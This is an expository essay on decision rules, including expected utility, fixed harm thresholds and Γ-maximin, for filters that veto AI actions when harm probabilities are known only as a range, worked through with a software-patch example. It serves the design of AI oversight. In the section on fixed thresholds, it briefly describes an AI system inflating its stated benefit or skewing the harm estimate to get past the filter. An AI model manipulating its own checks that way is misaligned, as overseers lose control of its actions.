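# Decision rules under imprecise probability for vetoing AI actions

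## The action filter, its default action and its range of harm probabilities

An action filter, also called a guardrail or gatekeeper, checks each action an AI system proposes before it takes effect, and permits it, vetoes it or passes it on for review. It constrains the system from outside, regardless of what the system's training has achieved. The filter needs an estimate of how likely the action is to cause harm and a decision rule that turns this estimate into a verdict. When the estimate is a single probability, the textbook rule weighs the expected benefit against the expected loss. Often, though, the evidence supports only a range of probabilities. The theory of imprecise probability offers several decision rules for such cases, and they can give opposite verdicts on the same action.

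An action filter checks actions one at a time, while the system runs, because an AI system can meet a very large number of situations. Developers usually test a model before release on a finite set of prompts. Dalrymple (2024) argues in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a British research programme, that passing these tests gives very little confidence about prompts outside the set. Because nobody can test every pair of query and output in advance, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* to examine each candidate output or action as it comes up and to decline it if harm is too probable.

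### What the filter receives and what it returns

In the 2024 set-up of Bengio and colleagues, the filter receives a state *s*, which is the AI system's situation, and an action *a* that the system is considering. Harm is a variable *H* that equals 1 if a violation of the safety specification follows and 0 otherwise. The filter uses a collection of theories, each a complete probabilistic account of how the environment behaves, and each theory gives its own harm probability for the pair (*s*, *a*). This probability is the sum, over all possible next states, of the probability that the theory gives to the state times the probability that the state counts as harmful.

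*AI Safety* (2026) describes a filter that estimates benefits, harms and uncertainty and compares them with preset limits, using a proposed software patch as its example. Suppose a software agent proposes to install a patch on a company's server, and the harm in question is lost customer data. Under one theory, the patch will clash with the backup routine with probability 0.01, and a clash destroys customer data one time in five, so the probability of harm is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. A second theory accounts for past installations equally well and differs only in the probability of a clash, which it puts at 0.15. Its harm probability is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, fifteen times as high.

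Theories can differ on the meaning of harm as well as on the facts. The 2024 paper assumes that someone has specified harm, possibly in ordinary language, and treats any ambiguity in the wording as one of the ways the theories differ. If one reading of "damage to customers" includes an hour without service and another does not, the range of harm probabilities widens, even when everyone agrees on what the patch will do.

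The simplest filters either admit or reject an action. The 2024 paper defines a guardrail as an algorithm that determines whether an action is admissible in its context, and an agent may not choose an action that the guardrail rejects. When a filter uses a range of probabilities, some decision rules can also leave a case undecided by keeping both the proposed action and whatever would happen in its place. The designer then has to settle what the system does next, such as escalating the case to a person, gathering more evidence, or treating "undecided" as a veto.

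### The default action

The default action is what happens when the filter vetoes a proposed action, and its form depends on the system. In an experiment in the 2024 paper, the agent picks another action from those that pass the filter, and the episode ends if none does. Scientist AI, a design discussed below, can discard the output, hand the task to a simpler AI system with narrower limits, or defer to humans. Dalrymple asks for a backup policy that takes over when verification of the main policy fails. The backup performs the task less well but has stronger guarantees of staying within the safety specification.

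A filter cannot judge an action by its harm probability alone, because the default action may also carry a risk. Doing nothing is harmless for a chatbot that declines a question. For a controller that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, one of the applications Dalrymple has in mind, doing nothing can be harmful because supply and demand keep changing. A one per cent chance of a blackout is alarming when the default action carries almost no risk, but it is preferable to a default with a ten per cent chance.

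Both proposals discussed below define harm relative to a default action. Dalrymple's example of a specification limits the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have escaped injury had the AI done nothing, so accidents that would have happened anyway do not count against the controller. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) measure the harm of giving an answer by how much it raises the odds of harm compared with abstaining. The choice of default therefore matters as much as the estimate of harm. If the designer overstates how safe the default is, the filter will refuse too much.

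### Utilities, and what a set of probabilities does to them

Decision theory compares the two options using utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is. An option's expected utility under a given probability distribution is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. For example, an option that yields 3 units of utility if a fair coin lands heads and 2 if it lands tails has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5. The zero of the scale is a matter of convention, since adding the same amount to every outcome's utility does not change how options compare. Setting the default action at zero is convenient because the proposed action is then better than the default if its expected utility is positive and worse if it is negative.

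Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, supposes that a coin's probability of heads lies somewhere between 0.28 and 0.7 and offers a choice of six bets. The bet with the highest expected utility changes when the probability of heads passes 0.4, and again when it passes two thirds. Because both points lie inside the range, choosing a single probability in effect chooses the bet too, and nothing in the evidence supports that choice.

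The alternative is to keep every probability distribution that the evidence allows. The set of these distributions is called a credal set. Theorists usually require it to be closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary, and convex, meaning that it contains every weighted mixture of any two of its members. For an event that either happens or does not, such as a coin landing heads or an action causing harm, a credal set amounts to an interval of probabilities. The set attaches no weights to its members, so a probability near the middle of the interval is no more credible than one near the edge.

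The smallest probability that the credal set gives to an event is the event's lower probability, and the largest is its upper probability. For heads these are 0.28 and 0.7, so for tails they are 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and 1 − 0.28 = 0.72. The lower probabilities of heads and tails add up to 0.58, which is 0.42 less than 1. This difference equals the width of the interval and measures how imprecisely the evidence determines the probability.

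Lower and upper expected utility are likewise the smallest and largest expected utility that an option has across the set. Consider a bet that pays 4 for heads and nothing for tails. Its lower expected utility is 0.28 × 4 = 1.12 and its upper expected utility is 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. Another of Troffaes's bets pays ½ for heads and 3 for tails. Its lower expected utility, 0.7 × ½ + 0.3 × 3 = 1.25, comes from the upper probability of heads, and its upper expected utility, 0.28 × ½ + 0.72 × 3 = 2.3, comes from the lower probability. A risky action resembles the second bet, in that its lower expected utility comes from the upper probability of the bad outcome. With two outcomes, expected utility is linear in the probability, so only the two ends of the interval need checking. With any finite number of outcomes and stated bounds, a computer can find both values by linear programming, a standard method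 for optimising under linear constraints.

Troffaes's list also includes a bet that pays 2.35 however the coin lands, so the bet's lower and upper expected utilities are equal. The same is true of a default action with a known, fixed outcome.

If a credal set contains a single distribution, the decision rules reduce to ordinary expected utility. If it contains every possible distribution, it represents complete ignorance, and the lower expected utility of an option is the utility of its worst outcome. Inconsistent estimates produce no credal set at all. For example, if one module of a filter reports that the probability of harm is at least 0.02 and another reports that the probability of no harm is at least 0.99, the two minimums add up to 1.01 and no distribution satisfies both. The designer then has to repair the estimates before applying any decision rule.

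Troffaes assumes that the uncertain outcome does not depend on the decision. This is true of a coin toss but seems false of harm, since a patch that nobody installs destroys no data. His definitions still apply if the uncertain fact is whether the patch *would* destroy data if someone installed it, because the filter's verdict does not change that fact. From here on, the harm probability of an action, written *p*, is the probability of harm if the action goes ahead.

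### Two proposals and the beliefs they produce

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts the world but has no goals of its own. One part generates theories that fit the observed data, and another combines them to answer questions with probabilities. As a guardrail, it would estimate how likely another AI system's proposed action is to cause harm and block the action if the estimate crosses a threshold.

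Safeguarded AI is a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. In Dalrymple's original version, a gatekeeper would let an autonomous system operate only with a checkable guarantee, ideally a formal proof, that the probability of harm stays below an agreed bound. The guarantee would be relative to a mathematical model of the environment that human experts have audited.

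Scientist AI tends to produce a Bayesian posterior, a distribution that weights each theory by how well it predicted the data and by its prior plausibility, which is higher for simpler theories. Averaging the theories' harm probabilities with these weights gives one number, the posterior predictive probability. Bengio and his co-authors want the average because ordinary training can settle on one of several explanations that fit the data equally well, and the system then makes confident predictions from an arbitrary choice. They also want each question to have exactly one correct answer, since a system free to choose among several could use that freedom to steer events. A uniquely determined interval would also meet this requirement, so the second argument does not by itself favour the average. The 2025 paper leaves open whether the Bayesian method is neutral enough about which theories to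 consider.

Safeguarded AI tends to produce a set of probability distributions, because its modelling language allows quantities to which nobody assigns a probability. Dalrymple calls this nondeterministic or Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, and wants one framework to cover both this and Bayesian uncertainty. For example, a model of a power grid might leave open how many lines a storm will bring down. Each possible number gives its own distribution over what happens next, and a guarantee about the model has to hold for all of these distributions. In the May 2026 revision of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann considers a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before and shifts the emphasis to tools for modelling and verification. The revised thesis keeps both kinds of uncertainty and extends the programme's scope to imprecise probabilistic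 models.

The contrast is only a tendency, because some of the guardrails that Bengio and his co-authors tested in 2024 work with a set of plausible theories, and Dalrymple's thesis also allows methods that estimate ordinary conditional probabilities.

### The running example

The 2024 paper illustrates the difference between averaging theories and using the one with the highest harm probability by imagining a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Suppose a committee of seven considers the patch. Six members hold a theory that gives a harm probability of 0.002, and one holds a theory that gives 0.03. With equal votes, the average is (6 × 0.002 + 0.03) / 7 = 0.006. A filter that averages over theories uses this number, while a filter that treats both theories as possible without weighting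 them uses the interval from *p*_lo = 0.002 to *p*_hi = 0.03.

The utilities are as follows. If the patch does no harm, installing it brings a benefit *b* = 1. If it destroys data, it brings a loss *L* = 99. The default action is to leave the server as it is, which is worth 0 under every distribution. (A server without the patch may well carry risks of its own, and a later section drops this simplification.) The units are arbitrary, and what matters is the ratio: the harm is 99 times as bad as the benefit is good. For a harm probability *p*, the expected utility of installing the patch is

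(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−99) = 1 − 100*p*.

Each additional percentage point of harm probability costs one unit, as much as the whole benefit. The three probabilities in the example give these values:

| Harm probability | Where it comes from | Expected utility of installing | Expected utility of the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | lower probability | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.006 | average over the seven theories | 0.4 | 0 |
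| 0.03 | upper probability | −2 | 0 |

The patch thus has an upper expected utility of 0.8 and a lower expected utility of −2, and some mixture of the two theories gives each value in between. The expected utility is zero at *p* = 0.01, which is inside the interval, so installing the patch is better under some of the distributions being considered and leaving the server alone is better under others.

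## Rejecting actions by expected utility and a harm threshold

The textbook rule uses a single harm probability *p* and chooses the option with the higher expected utility. For any benefit *b* and loss *L*, with the default worth 0, proceeding is better when

(1 − *p*)*b* − *pL* > 0.

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *b* > *p*(*b* + *L*), so the condition is

*p* < *b* / (*b* + *L*).

The right-hand side is the caution threshold *C*. For the patch, *C* = 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01, so a filter that uses the committee's average of 0.006 permits it. When *p* equals *C*, the options have equal expected utility, and the threshold rule vetoes.

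The same formula appears in medicine as a rule for treating patients whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that Pauker and Kassirer's model recommends treatment when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. A veto corresponds to treatment, since it saves *L* if the action would have caused harm and forfeits *b* if it would not. Substituting *L* for *B* and *b* for *H* therefore gives *C*.

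Two errors can distort *C*. The first is measuring gains and losses from different starting points. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, recommends measuring everything from the agent's position before the decision. If a designer counts a working patch as a gain of 1 unit and vetoing it as a loss of 1 unit, the same benefit is counted twice and the threshold becomes 2/101, nearly 0.02. The second error is counting the same uncertainty in both the probability and the loss, which Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against in medicine. The patch's harm probability already includes the one-in-five chance that a clash destroys data. If the designer also reduces the loss to a fifth of its value, 19.8, the threshold rises to about 0.048.

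Setting a threshold implies a judgment about the stakes, even if nobody writes the utilities down. The left side of *C* / (1 − *C*) = *b* / *L* is the threshold expressed as odds. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives the example of a doctor who treats at a 5% risk of disease, which implies that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times worse than treating someone unnecessarily. Similarly, a filter with *C* = 0.01 applies the patch's ratio of 99 to 1 to every action it checks.

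If the filter can also send an action to a person, the same arithmetic produces two cut-offs. Suppose a reviewer always reaches the right verdict and each review reduces utility by 0.3 units. Escalating the patch is then worth (1 − *p*) − 0.3, which beats permitting it once *p* exceeds 0.3/99, about 0.003, and beats vetoing it until *p* reaches 0.7. At *p* = 0.006, escalation is worth 0.694 and permission only 0.4. The filter escalates here because review loses so little utility, even though the probability is precise. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) analyses an older rule of this kind, Chow's rule, for classifiers that may decline to answer at a penalty *c*. With *c* = 0.2, the classifier answers whenever a label's probability is above 0.8, so it makes no difference whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. An action filter's decision likewise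 depends only on which side of the cut-off *p* lies. An interval entirely below *C* would be enough to decide, but the patch's interval contains *C*.

### Stakes that differ between actions

The formula gives each action its own threshold. Only the ratio of *L* to *b* matters, so a fixed *C* agrees with expected utility at every value of *p* only if *b* and *L* are the same for every action, or at least stay in the same proportion. Suppose the patch is due on a server whose data are worth far more, so that *L* = 1,000,000 while *b* is still 1. The correct threshold is now 1/1,000,001, about one in a million. A filter that keeps *C* = 0.01 is ten thousand times too lax, and it permits actions with enormous expected losses:

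| Action | *b* | *L* | Correct threshold | *p* | Expected utility | Filter with *C* = 0.01 | Expected-utility verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in the running example | 1 | 99 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.4 | permit | permit |
| Patch on the critical server | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.006 | −5,999 | permit | veto |
| Change that an operator can easily undo | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.96 | veto | permit |

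The last row shows the opposite error, where the possible loss is no larger than the benefit and a one per cent threshold blocks actions that are almost pure gain.

In Elkan's example of a bank that screens credit card payments, the threshold for refusal falls as the payment grows. Approving a fraudulent payment of *x* dollars loses *x*, and approving a legitimate one earns 0.02*x*. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. Approving and refusing have equal expected value when the probability of fraud is (20 + 0.02*x*) / (40 + 1.02*x*). The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment when that probability reaches about 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it reaches about 4%. Elkan concludes that refusing a large payment can be rational even when it is most likely legitimate.

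Several AI filters nevertheless use the same cut-off for every action. Bengio and colleagues did so in their 2024 experiment, applying one value of *C* throughout, including in a guardrail that uses the posterior predictive probability. *CORA* (2026) describes a filter for agents that operate mobile apps. It gives each proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1 and executes the action if the score does not exceed a cut-off, which is calibrated to control how often the agent carries out a harmful step. Every harmful step counts equally, so sending a message to the wrong person would count as much as emptying a bank account.

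The 2026 proposal by Bengio and colleagues applies its cut-off to the rise in the log-odds of harm relative to abstention. The threshold therefore depends on the default action but still not on the stakes. A cut-off at doubled odds would block an answer that raises the probability of harm from one in a million to two in a million, just as it would block one that raises it from 10% to about 18%.

### The case for a fixed threshold

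One reason to keep a fixed threshold is that utilities are hard to state. There is no agreed way to weigh a working backup against a customer's lost records, let alone against loss of life. A fixed *C* still implies a ratio between such outcomes, but people have to judge it only once, before anyone knows which actions will come up. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, see this as an advantage when companies decide whether to release a model. A company has strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and a limit set in advance makes that harder. They also note that a fixed threshold gives companies a stronger incentive to produce low risk estimates.

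A fixed threshold is also easier to audit. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make a similar point about training neural networks, where developers often add a weighted penalty for violating a requirement instead of imposing the requirement itself. Outsiders can check and contest a stated limit, and raising it is a visible change. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning. In a filter that computes expected utility, *L* is the penalty weight. Reducing it from 99 to 49 doubles the filter's threshold to 0.02, and the change could look like a better estimate of the harm from lost data.

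Ramirez and colleagues' practical objection to penalties, that developers need many training runs to find the right weight (seven in one of their examples), does not apply here because *b* and *L* convert directly into *C*. Their accountability argument still applies, though a company could answer much of it by publishing its utilities. They also limit their case to non-negotiable requirements and accept that penalties may suit goals that trade off against one another.

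The patch is also open to manipulation, because the most likely source of *b* is the AI system that wants to act. If the filter accepts the system's figure, claiming a benefit of 100 instead of 1 raises the patch's threshold from 0.01 to about 0.5. A fixed threshold prevents this, although the system may still try to influence the estimate of *p*. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, generally favours good judgement over strict rules because rules fail to anticipate every situation. It makes an exception where errors are severe, where individual judgement may not be robust enough, or where the absence of firm commitments would invite manipulation. A filter for high-stakes actions plausibly meets all three conditions.

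Other industries take a middle course by tying the limit to the severity of the harm. Koessler and colleagues cite an American aviation standard under which failures that prevent safe flight and landing should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. Regulators often set several pairs of likelihood and severity, so that the permitted frequency of an accident falls as the number of deaths rises. An action filter could do the same with a few published severity classes, each with its own *C*. The designer would then have to classify the harm, which is much easier than quantifying it, and the limits would stay open to inspection.

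AI companies have mostly not adopted such limits for their release decisions. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they rely on capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a model can perform certain dangerous tasks, and use capability as a stand-in for likelihood and severity. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes translating company thresholds into expected harm, excluding harm that would occur anyway, and comparing the harm that AI adds with an acceptable range. In its June 2026 calibration, public access to the most advanced models falls above the range and purely internal use below it, but the paper presents its dollar figures as illustrative. A ceiling on expected harm *pL* gives nearly the same rule as expected utility when *p* is small and the benefit is roughly constant, since *p* < *b*/*L* is then nearly equivalent to *p* < *C*.

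Koessler and colleagues advise companies to let risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. A filter that checks thousands of actions cannot deliberate over each one, but it could approximate this advice by using two thresholds and escalating any action whose risk falls between them. British nuclear regulators also use two thresholds. They consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Such limits cover a year or an hour of operation, whereas *C* applies to a single action, so the combined risk from many permitted actions needs a separate limit.

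### How the verdict depends on the prior

Even with the right threshold, the verdict can be wrong if *p* is inaccurate. If one more member of the committee adopts the higher harm probability, the average becomes (5 × 0.002 + 2 × 0.03) / 7 = 0.01, which equals *C*, and the filter vetoes. Both theories fit the data equally well, so the split of votes reflects the prior, which is the weight each theory had before any data came in.

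The problem persists when the filter has past data. Suppose a company has installed similar patches 100 times without losing data, and wants to know the probability that the next installation will do harm. A common prior for the unknown long-run share of harmful installations is the Beta distribution, written Beta(*h*, *k*), which works like having already seen *h* harmful and *k* harmless trials. After *n* further trials without harm, the predicted probability of harm is *h* / (*h* + *k* + *n*). Beta(1, 1) makes every share between 0 and 1 equally likely, and Beta(2, 2) favours shares near one half. Beta(½, ½), known as the Jeffreys prior, favours shares near 0 and 1.

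| Prior | Harm probability after 100 harmless trials | Verdict at *C* = 0.01 | Harmless trials needed for permission, *L* = 99 | Harmless trials needed for permission, *L* = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(½, ½) | 0.5/101 ≈ 0.0050 | permit | 50 | about 500,000 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 1/102 ≈ 0.0098 | permit | 99 | about 1,000,000 |
| Beta(2, 2) | 2/104 ≈ 0.0192 | veto | 197 | about 2,000,000 |

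All three priors are symmetric between harm and no harm, and a designer could defend any of them as neutral. Yet after the same 100 trials, the filter permits the action under Beta(1, 1) and vetoes it under Beta(2, 2). Troffaes objects to this arbitrariness, which the filter's output does not show.

Bayesians have two main replies. One is to use a hierarchical model, which puts a prior on the priors. If Beta(1, 1) and Beta(2, 2) start with equal weight, a hundred harmless trials raise the weight on Beta(1, 1) to about 0.945, because such a run is about 17 times as probable under Beta(1, 1). The combined harm probability is then 0.0103, and the filter vetoes the action. If Beta(1, 1) starts with a weight of three quarters, the combined probability is 0.00998, and the filter permits the action. The hierarchical model reduces the disagreement between the priors, but the choice of initial weights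 is still arbitrary.

Hierarchical models help more when the second layer has its own data. If the company has records of thousands of other patches, and 0.4% of them destroyed data, the filter can start from that rate and give it the weight of, say, 100 trials. After the 100 harmless trials, the harm probability is 0.4/200 = 0.002. The verdict would be the same for any group rate below 2%, so even a sizeable error in the records would not change it. This approach offers little when the action has no comparable class, or when the harm has been too rare in that class to leave a record.

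The other reply is that data eventually outweigh the prior. Bengio and colleagues prove a version of this in their 2024 paper. If the true theory is among a countable set of distinct theories, has a prior weight above zero, and generates independent, identically distributed observations, the posterior almost surely converges on it. Convergence is faster when the theories' predictions differ more. Each observation raises the log odds of the true theory over a rival by, on average, their relative entropy, which measures how much the two distributions differ.

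This is reassuring for the patch. If the true harm probability is 0.002, the log odds against the rival value of 0.03 grow by about 0.023 per installation on average, so about 130 installations turn even odds into 20 to 1. If the true probability is one in a million and the rival theory says two in a million, the same change takes nearly ten million trials. The difference between these two theories matters because they lead to opposite verdicts when the benefit is 1 and the loss is between roughly 500,000 and 1,000,000.

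Estimates from different priors converge more with the number of harms observed than with the number of trials. After a long run of harmless trials, a Beta(2, 2) prior still gives about twice the harm probability that a Beta(1, 1) prior gives. The absolute difference shrinks towards zero, but the threshold for a severe harm is also close to zero, so the choice of prior can still change the verdict. After ten harms the ratio falls to about 12/11, but for a catastrophic harm, the filter exists to prevent those ten events. A working filter also blocks actions that seem harmful, so little evidence about them accumulates. The data that do accumulate depend on the filter's past verdicts, which violates the assumption that observations are independent.

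Estimating the probability of each step leading to the harm helps more than counting harms. Clashes with the backup routine are five times as common as lost data, so a few hundred installations would be enough to estimate roughly how often they happen, and a few dozen deliberate clashes on a test server would show how often they destroy data. The estimate is sound only if the model includes every route from the patch to lost data, and the allowance for missing routes again depends on the prior.

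### Coherence arguments for a single probability

Defenders of the single probability can accept all of this and still argue that a rational decision maker needs one. They can appeal to the sure-loss argument, associated with the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. Suppose one ticket pays 1 if the patch destroys data and another pays 1 if it does not. Someone who names 0.03 as a fair price for the first and 0.98 for the second will buy both for 1.01 and receive 1 whatever happens. Someone whose prices add up to less than 1 will lose money by selling both. Only prices that add up to 1 avoid a sure loss, and the same reasoning applied to other combinations of bets yields the remaining laws of probability.

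The argument assumes that a person has one price for each ticket and will both buy and sell at it. Troffaes, following the statistician Peter Walley, drops that assumption and reads a lower expected utility as the highest price someone will pay. With the patch's interval, a buyer pays up to 0.002 for the first ticket and up to 0.97 for the second, so both together cost at most 0.972 and return 1. A seller asks at least 0.03 for the first and 0.998 for the second, receiving at least 1.028 and paying out 1, so neither can suffer a sure loss. A sure loss arises exactly when no probability distribution satisfies the stated bounds, so the argument rules out an empty credal set but not one with many members.

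A veto commits the filter only to the default action. It does not oblige the filter to sell the same bet to an opponent, and without that obligation the opponent cannot construct the loss. This also answers a defender who might argue that the filter cannot avoid betting because it has to permit or veto.

The complete-class argument, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, compares whole policies by their expected utility under each theory separately, without relying on betting. A policy here is a verdict for every case, and it is inadmissible if another does at least as well under every theory and better under one. Suppose a second patch, for another server, has the same two theories and the same loss of 99 but a benefit of only 0.5. A filter that vetoes the first patch and permits the second has an expected utility of 0.301 if the harm probability is 0.002 and −2.485 if it is 0.03.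 Doing the reverse gives 0.8 and −2, which is better under both theories, so no weighting of the two could justify the first policy. More generally, Wald's theorem shows that, under certain conditions, every admissible policy maximises expected utility for some prior.

In its simplest form, the theorem assumes a finite number of theories, a known utility for each policy under each theory, and the freedom to randomise between policies. It does not apply to a filter if the set of theories omits the true one or if nobody can quantify a loss. Even where it applies, the theorem does not identify the prior. In the example, permitting both patches is optimal if the theory with the higher harm probability has a weight below about 0.11, permitting only the first is optimal between about 0.11 and 0.29, and vetoing both is optimal above about 0.29. The committee's one vote in seven falls in the middle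 range. A filter that used the upper probability of 0.03 for both patches would veto both, and this policy is also admissible.

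## Γ-maximin: rejecting by the worst probability in the set

A filter that judges the patch by 0.03, the highest harm probability in the credal set, applies Γ-maximin. The rule finds each option's lowest expected utility across the set and chooses the option for which this value is highest. Γ (gamma) is the statisticians' symbol for the set of distributions. Troffaes compares the choice to a game against nature, an opponent that picks the distribution with the lowest expected gain.

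One of his six bets on the coin pays 3 for heads and 2 for tails. Its expected utility is lowest when heads has probability 0.28, so its lower expected utility is 0.28 × 3 + 0.72 × 2 = 2.28. The constant bet pays 2.35 either way, and for the other four bets the lower expected utility is 1.25 or less. Γ-maximin therefore chooses the constant bet, although no probability in the range makes it the best of the six, a peculiarity discussed in the next section.

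The rule evaluates each option under its own worst distribution, so it can compare expected utilities that no single distribution would produce together. This does not matter for the patch, because the default action is worth 0 under every distribution. The lowest expected utility of installing the patch is −2, so Γ-maximin vetoes it, even though six of the seven committee members hold a theory on which installing is worth 0.8.

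### Why the rule amounts to a limit on the upper probability

For an action with benefit *b* and loss *L*, the expected utility at harm probability *p* is *b* − *p*(*b* + *L*). Since *b* + *L* is positive, this falls as *p* rises, and its minimum over the credal set lies at *p*_hi. (The set is closed, so it contains a distribution that gives *p*_hi.) The lower expected utility of proceeding is therefore *b* − *p*_hi(*b* + *L*), and that of the default is 0. Γ-maximin permits the action exactly when

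*b* − *p*_hi(*b* + *L*) > 0, which is the same as *p*_hi < *b* / (*b* + *L*) = *C*.

As before, a tie leads to a veto. The rule is thus the threshold rule with *p*_hi in place of *p*. The lower probability has no effect, so the filter makes the same decision about the patch whether its harm probability is known only to lie between 0.002 and 0.03 or is known to be 0.03.

The proof assumes a single kind of harm. Suppose the patch can also cause a short outage, with a loss of 4. One theory gives lost data a probability of 0.005 and an outage 0.05, so installing is worth 0.945 − 0.495 − 0.2 = 0.25. A second theory gives lost data a probability of 0.02 and an outage 0, so installing is worth 0.98 − 1.98 = −1. The second theory has a lower total probability of harm but also a lower expected utility. The filter therefore has to find the theory with the lowest expected utility, because a filter that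 used only the upper probability of "some harm" would pick the first theory as the worst.

When a finite list of bounds defines the credal set, the minimum lies at one of the set's corners. Utkin and Augustin (2005), in *Powerful algorithms for decision making under partial prior information and general ambiguity*, point out that the number of corners can reach the factorial of the number of outcomes, which is more than three million for ten outcomes. They show how to find the Γ-maximin choice with a single linear programme, without listing the corners.

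### Choosing an option and screening options

A designer can also use the limit on *p*_hi as a constraint. The filter then removes every option whose upper harm probability reaches the limit, and the choice among the rest follows some other goal, often the AI system's own. This constraint and Γ-maximin are easy to confuse because they agree on a single proposed action with a known benefit.

They differ when there are three options. Suppose the vendor improves the patch so that its harm probability is 0.009 under the more pessimistic theory. The software agent can install it everywhere at once, for a benefit of 1, or on only part of the server, for a benefit of 0.6. The loss is still 99, and six of the seven committee members still hold the more optimistic theory.

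| Option | Benefit | Harm probabilities | Lower expected utility | Expected utility with the committee's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the server alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Install on part of the server | 0.6 | 0.001 to 0.002 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Install everywhere | 1 | 0.002 to 0.009 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

Γ-maximin chooses the partial installation. An upper-probability constraint with a limit of 0.01 permits all three options, and an agent that then maximises either benefit or average expected utility installs the patch everywhere. The constraint takes no account of how far below the limit an option's upper probability is.

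An action filter usually sees one proposal at a time. If the agent proposes to install everywhere, the filter compares that with the default, finds 0.10 against 0, and permits it. It does not evaluate the partial installation, because the agent did not propose it. A filter that applies Γ-maximin to each proposal separately therefore only screens proposals. For the system as a whole to follow Γ-maximin, the filter would need the complete list of options.

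The two rules can also disagree about a single proposal when its benefit is uncertain. Suppose the harm probability is exactly 0.005, but the chance that a harmless installation fixes anything ranges from 0.3 to 1 across the theories. The constraint passes the action because 0.005 is below 0.01. Γ-maximin uses the theory with the lowest chance of success, which gives an expected utility of 0.995 × 0.3 − 0.005 × 99, or about −0.2. It therefore vetoes an action that is probably harmless, because the installation may not fix anything. A constraint can also reject every option, including the default if it is risky enough, whereas Γ-maximin can always choose the option with the highest worst-case expected utility.

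### Ellsberg's urns and the axioms

Part of the case for Γ-maximin is that some choices seem sensible but can't be explained by any single probability. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described situations in which many reasonable people do not want to follow the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms, which imply expected utility. In one, an urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and a second urn holds 100 balls that are black or red in unknown proportions. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a chosen urn has a chosen colour. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer to bet on the first urn. If they prefer it for black, they must think black has a probability below one half in the second urn, and the same goes for red. The two probabilities would then add up to less than 1.

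Γ-maximin accounts for the pattern. Suppose the $100 has utility 1 and the credal set allows any share of black balls in the second urn from 0.4 to 0.6. For a bet on either colour, the lowest expected utility across the set is then 0.5 with the first urn and 0.4 with the second.

In a one-urn version, the urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets adds a prize for yellow to both bets in the first pair, and under Savage's sure-thing principle, adding the same prize to both options should not reverse the preference. Γ-maximin does reverse it, because the lower probability of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for black, but 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". When Ellsberg tried such choices on other theorists,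 some of them, including Savage himself, chose in ways that violated Savage's axioms.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, found axioms that characterise the rule, and the published version followed in 1989. Their axioms concern a person's preferences among acts, where an act gives a lottery over outcomes for each possible state of the world. Some are standard. The preferences must rank all acts without cycles and must be continuous, and an act that is at least as good in every state must be at least as good overall. The two distinctive axioms are these:

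- Certainty independence: if a person prefers *f* to *g*, the preference survives when both are mixed in the same proportion with an act whose result does not depend on the state.
- Uncertainty aversion: if *f* and *g* are equally good, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.

Ordinary expected utility has a stronger independence axiom, under which a preference between two acts survives mixing both with any third act. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that this ignores hedging. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues give an example in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. Act *f* yields 1 in the first of two states and 0 in the second, *g* does the reverse, and *h* yields 0.4 in both. The probability of the first state lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Γ-maximin prefers *h*, whose lowest expected utility is 0.4, to *f*, whose lowest is 0.25. An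 equal mixture of *f* and *g* yields 0.5 in both states, while an equal mixture of *h* and *g* yields 0.2 in the first state and 0.7 in the second, so its lowest expected utility is 0.325. Γ-maximin therefore prefers the mixture containing *f*, because *g* yields 1 exactly where *f* yields 0. Mixing with a constant act provides no such hedge, so certainty independence still holds.

By the theorem, a person's preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when, for some utility function and some closed, convex set of probability distributions, the person ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over the set. The set is unique unless the person is indifferent among all acts.

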